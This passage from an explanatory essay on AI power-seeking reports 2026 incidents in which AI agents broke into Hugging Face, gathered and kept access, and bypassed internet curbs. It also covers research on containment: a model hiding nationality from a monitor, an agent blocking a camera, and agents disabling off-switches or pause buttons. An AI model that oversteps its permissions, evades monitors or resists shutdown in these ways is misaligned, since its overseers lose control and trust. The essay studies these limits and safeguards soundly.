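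Other evidence is harder to explain as agents pursuing only their own tasks. Many of the agents worked on tools that would help with everybody's tasks, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. OpenAI offers an explanation that doesn't involve a desire for power. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the habit may have carried over to unofficial channels. In that case, the agents were cooperating as they had been trained to, but on a project they should never have joined. The group still gathered access faster than any of its members could have alone.

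The two readings also overlap. Even a narrow goal can lead to instrumental convergence, as in Omohundro's example of a chess robot. An agent that seizes servers whenever they might help with its current task is seeking power, as most researchers define it. The remaining disagreement is about how far the behaviour extends. If an agent takes access only when it is stuck and drops it afterwards, developers need better tasks and tighter permissions, but an agent that gathers access for future use, or protects it from people, would be much harder to correct.

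John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that AI has escaped human control in the way science fiction describes, and suspects that companies benefit from making their systems sound powerful. Schneier replies that similar behaviour has since appeared in government tests, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. He is probably right about that, but repetition doesn't settle which reading is correct. Experiments with the same models could do more:

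- Give agents a version of the task that they can solve. If they were only trying to finish, most should stop looking for ways around the rules.
- Tell them truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. The attempts to learn how it works should end.
- Leave extra access available after the task is complete. An agent that keeps or hides it has a use for power beyond that task.
- Offer a resource that could help with later tasks but not with the present one.
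- Retrain the model without rewarding the shortcuts, then see whether it still seeks access on unfamiliar tasks.

The SysAdmin test comes close to the third experiment because it would have flagged an agent that left itself a way back into the machine. It showed few signs of any kind of self-preservation, but its models had little to gain from returning. The 93% figure for the Hugging Face agents suggests how the first experiment would turn out, although the agents on solvable tasks also had less time to find the message board before they finished.

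The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered neither question. Outsiders usually have even less information. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that nobody intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12% gave the exact model and version, so other researchers can rarely repeat an incident with one condition changed.

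## What limits the growth of a learning system's power?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept access for about two and a half days, until their runs ended or Hugging Face locked them out. To accumulate power, a system or its owner has to gain it, keep it and use it to gain more, so anything that reliably blocks one of these steps is a limit. Some limits are unplanned. Researchers have tried to build others into training, and organisations can add more through staffing, contracts and law.

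### Limits that nobody planned

Influence over a fixed set of choices has a limit. If a video feed already determines what its users watch on 90 evenings out of 100, better recommendations can add at most ten more. To keep growing, its operator needs more users or influence over other choices, such as what users buy. These diminishing returns weaken the feedback loop between usage data and a better product, but they don't stop a rich company from entering another market.

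Competition limits the share of power one company can hold. The leading AI company has changed often since 2024, which suggests that this limit has worked in AI. Competition can also make it risky for an AI system to seek power openly, since rivals may retaliate. But it doesn't weaken selection for products that customers find hard to leave, and it puts a firm that waits for human approval at a disadvantage when its rivals don't wait. Competition can therefore keep power spread among companies while most people lose influence.

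Physical and legal bottlenecks limit how quickly an AI system can turn its capabilities into income and control. An AI system may propose a new drug in an afternoon, but patients have to take it for months before anyone knows whether it works. Data centres need chips, electricity and planning permission. There are fewer such delays in persuasion, because a chatbot that already talks to millions of people needs no further approval to influence them.

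### How slowly will people adopt AI?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds a general argument on such bottlenecks. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to arrive "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products that use it, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Testing the model doesn't show whether the editor is useful.

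Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence mainly from decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement required cautious testing on real roads, whereas AlphaZero mastered games such as chess within hours by playing against itself.

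The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the main reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The group also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the long delay in self-driving cars may reflect how poorly current systems learn from limited experience, which could improve.

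Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but replies that gradual growth can still be extremely fast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly objects that a slow start doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble past technologies.

The figure for doctors shows that use can spread quickly, but delegated authority may spread much more slowly, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still makes the decision herself. But AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, which is a strong point against relying on slow adoption. Slow adoption could delay gradual disempowerment by decades, because that requires most of the economy to automate, yet have little effect on a coup, which needs only a few organisations to do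 so.

Extra time also helps only if people know what to watch for. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and some effects of sycophancy surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many predicted has not materialised.

### Training that ignores later rewards

Instrumental reasoning depends on later rewards, so one way to interrupt it is to stop those rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

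For example, the shop agent logs in to the customer records because its later answers then get more reward. Under MONA, training reinforces the login only if an overseer approves of it. If the overseer sees no reason for the agent to create a second administrator account, training doesn't reinforce that step, even if the account would lead to a lot of reward next week.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with only two steps. In one of these, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers kept back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

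In the other, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't flag this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

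The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes when its planning horizon was long enough, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA does not fix single-step problems. A flattering answer that earns an immediate thumbs-up is just as rewarding under MONA, and an agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Approval also has to be based on judgment rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the loan model went back to encoding nationality.

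That failure matters when a company chooses among model versions. The company could train every version with MONA and then release whichever one brought back the most users after a month, which would again favour long-run influence. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in short-sighted learners, and their remedy, context swapping, did not work in the simulated news feed.

MONA's drawback is that agents can't learn good strategies that their overseers fail to recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves initially looked like a blunder to experts. In January 2025, well before the incidents of 2026, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they considered the dangers limited and monitoring sufficient.

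### A penalty for changing what the agent can achieve

Another approach leaves long-term planning in place but charges the agent for gaining or losing options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call it *attainable utility preservation*. Their agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where

- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s;
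- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on some other goal i after taking that action;
- ∅ means doing nothing for one step;
- λ sets how heavy the penalty is, and the sums run over all the other goals.

The other goals can be random. Suppose the designer has picked three such goals, and the shop agent has to correct one customer's address. The agent can open that customer's record or take control of the whole database, which is slightly faster.

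| Action | Ordinary reward | Achievable on the three other goals | Total change | Score with λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Open one record | 1.0 | 11, 10, 19 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Take control of the database | 1.2 | 18, 17, 27 | 22 | 0.83 |

Without the penalty, the agent takes control of the database. Once λ exceeds 0.4, it prefers the single record, although nobody told it that controlling the database was wrong.

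The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve because a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to disable its off switch. Disabling the switch is a gain, since the agent can then achieve more than it could if people had switched it off.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent might wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its off switch. A version that could simulate several steps ahead got the best outcome in all five. A version without this ability failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. For a goal that rewards staying on, this comparison gave an unscaled penalty of 1, while a comparison with being shut down would have given 250.

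Choosing λ means trading off safety against usefulness. In these tests, small values allowed side effects, while an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing also ended its chance to achieve anything else. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later found that the method could work in larger simulated worlds with a single random goal, adding only modest overhead.

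*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three obstacles to using the original method: it requires calculating the best achievable result for every extra goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Overman and Bayati's version replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and makes the penalty heavier after each harmful outcome and lighter after each safe one. Weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks. But the adjustment works only if someone notices the harm, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach.

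Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for gaining power through its own actions, but it penalizes gradual gains less. Under the formula above, an agent that doubles everything it could achieve in one step receives a penalty of λ. If it does so in ten equal steps, the penalties total about 0.72λ, because the denominator grows with each step. Power gained through delegation carries no penalty, as when a manager widens the agent's permissions while the agent does nothing.

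### Rewarding an agent for what people can do

An agent could also lose reward whenever people lose power, whatever the cause. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that estimates, for each person, the chance that they would reach each of many possible goals if they tried, without trying to guess which goals they want. The agent squares these chances and adds them up. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, scores 4 × (½)² = 1.

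The agent then combines the scores in a way that gives most weight to people with little power. At the setting Heitzig and Potham choose, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains to two others might. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a newer theoretical paper by the same researchers, gives a formula by which protecting that person against the combined gains of a million others would take a setting of about 20 instead of 1.

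The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid world with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but with only one person there, the agent never had to weigh one person's power against another's.

Heitzig and Potham also describe ways the objective could go wrong. The agent might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance if its research produced findings only it could understand.

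The agent would also usually disable a button that destroyed it, since people would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if people were likely to press it or if the agent's help gave them much power. The more people depended on the agent, the stronger its reason to prevent a pause. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small chance that it will later act randomly or against people, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it, but they have not tested this.

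Of the three designs, only this one directly counts the power people lose through delegation. It doesn't address market selection, because companies would have to want such an agent. Many customers would presumably prefer an agent that served them over one that protected their competitors' options.

### Permissions that expire and people who stay in practice

Organisations can limit what an agent keeps by making its permissions expire, which doesn't require a new training method. Suppose an agent receives two new permissions a week. If they last indefinitely, it has 104 after a year, but if each one expires after four weeks and none is renewed, it never has more than eight. Expiry prevents the second step of accumulation, though staff have to spend some time renewing the permissions that the agent still needs. It works badly if they renew everything without checking, as people tend to after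 many requests, and it is too slow to stop an agent that does its damage in a weekend.

An organisation depends less on an AI system if it keeps people who can do the same work. An insurer could pay two clerks £100,000 a year between them to decide 5,000 randomly chosen claims without AI. They would stay in practice and could train others, so the insurer could take the work back more cheaply. The insurer could also compare their decisions with the system's. If the clerks rejected about 10% of their claims, the insurer could estimate their rejection rate across all claims to within about 0.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice if the system began rejecting 12%.

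Without such people, the right to overrule a system can become empty. In the extreme case Clark describes, people formally keep a veto but can never use it. However, an insurer's clerks can do nothing about a laboratory that gains power through its own unreleased systems.

Outside audits are more useful there because they make it harder for a company to hide what its best system can do. They can also counteract selection if auditors look for traits that customers don't notice. But auditors need access, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not run the main model involved. An audit that finds nothing wrong also does not reduce the company's lead or its customers' dependence.

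### Competition and control over data

A regulator could weaken the feedback loop between users and product quality by making a leading company share its usage records with rivals. Vincent and colleagues prefer to give the people who supply the data more bargaining power. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, a journalist or researcher who negotiates alone has little power over an AI company. Vincent and colleagues propose that data suppliers bargain together, through organisations they trust, over pay, reporting duties and limits on how companies use their work. Chatbot users could bargain in the same way over records of their use. Bargaining together is one of Emerson's four responses to dependence.

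Competition law may hinder joint bargaining because regulators could treat it as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create clear exemptions. They doubt that top-down regulation will be enough by itself, because AI companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate their rules.

Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether such bargaining would reduce concentration. Bargaining might even increase concentration, because a licence fee of £50 million is a small expense for a company with £50 billion in revenue but would take half the budget of a start-up with £100 million. Forced sharing helps the start-up but gives the people behind the data less control over it. Neither policy affects a lead that comes from computing power or from AI systems that speed up research.

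### Pausing and withdrawing models in 2026

All these institutional limits depend on a developer still being able to stop. Events in 2026 are good evidence that developers can, at least before release. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

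In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

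A training pause stops a developer from reinforcing bad habits while it looks for their cause. Shelving a model prevents customers from becoming dependent on it. Neither measure reduces customers' dependence on models they already use. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because it controlled the only copies and no hospital or insurer had built its work around them. Withdrawing GPT-4o, which people already used, was harder, even though many of them stood to lose only a favourite chatbot. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

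The August pauses are weaker evidence about commercial pressure. They lasted only weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work that month, so neither was slowing down alone. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it had a new flagship to sell while it held back the next version. Holding back a profitable model for a year while a rival sold an equally good one would cost a company far more.
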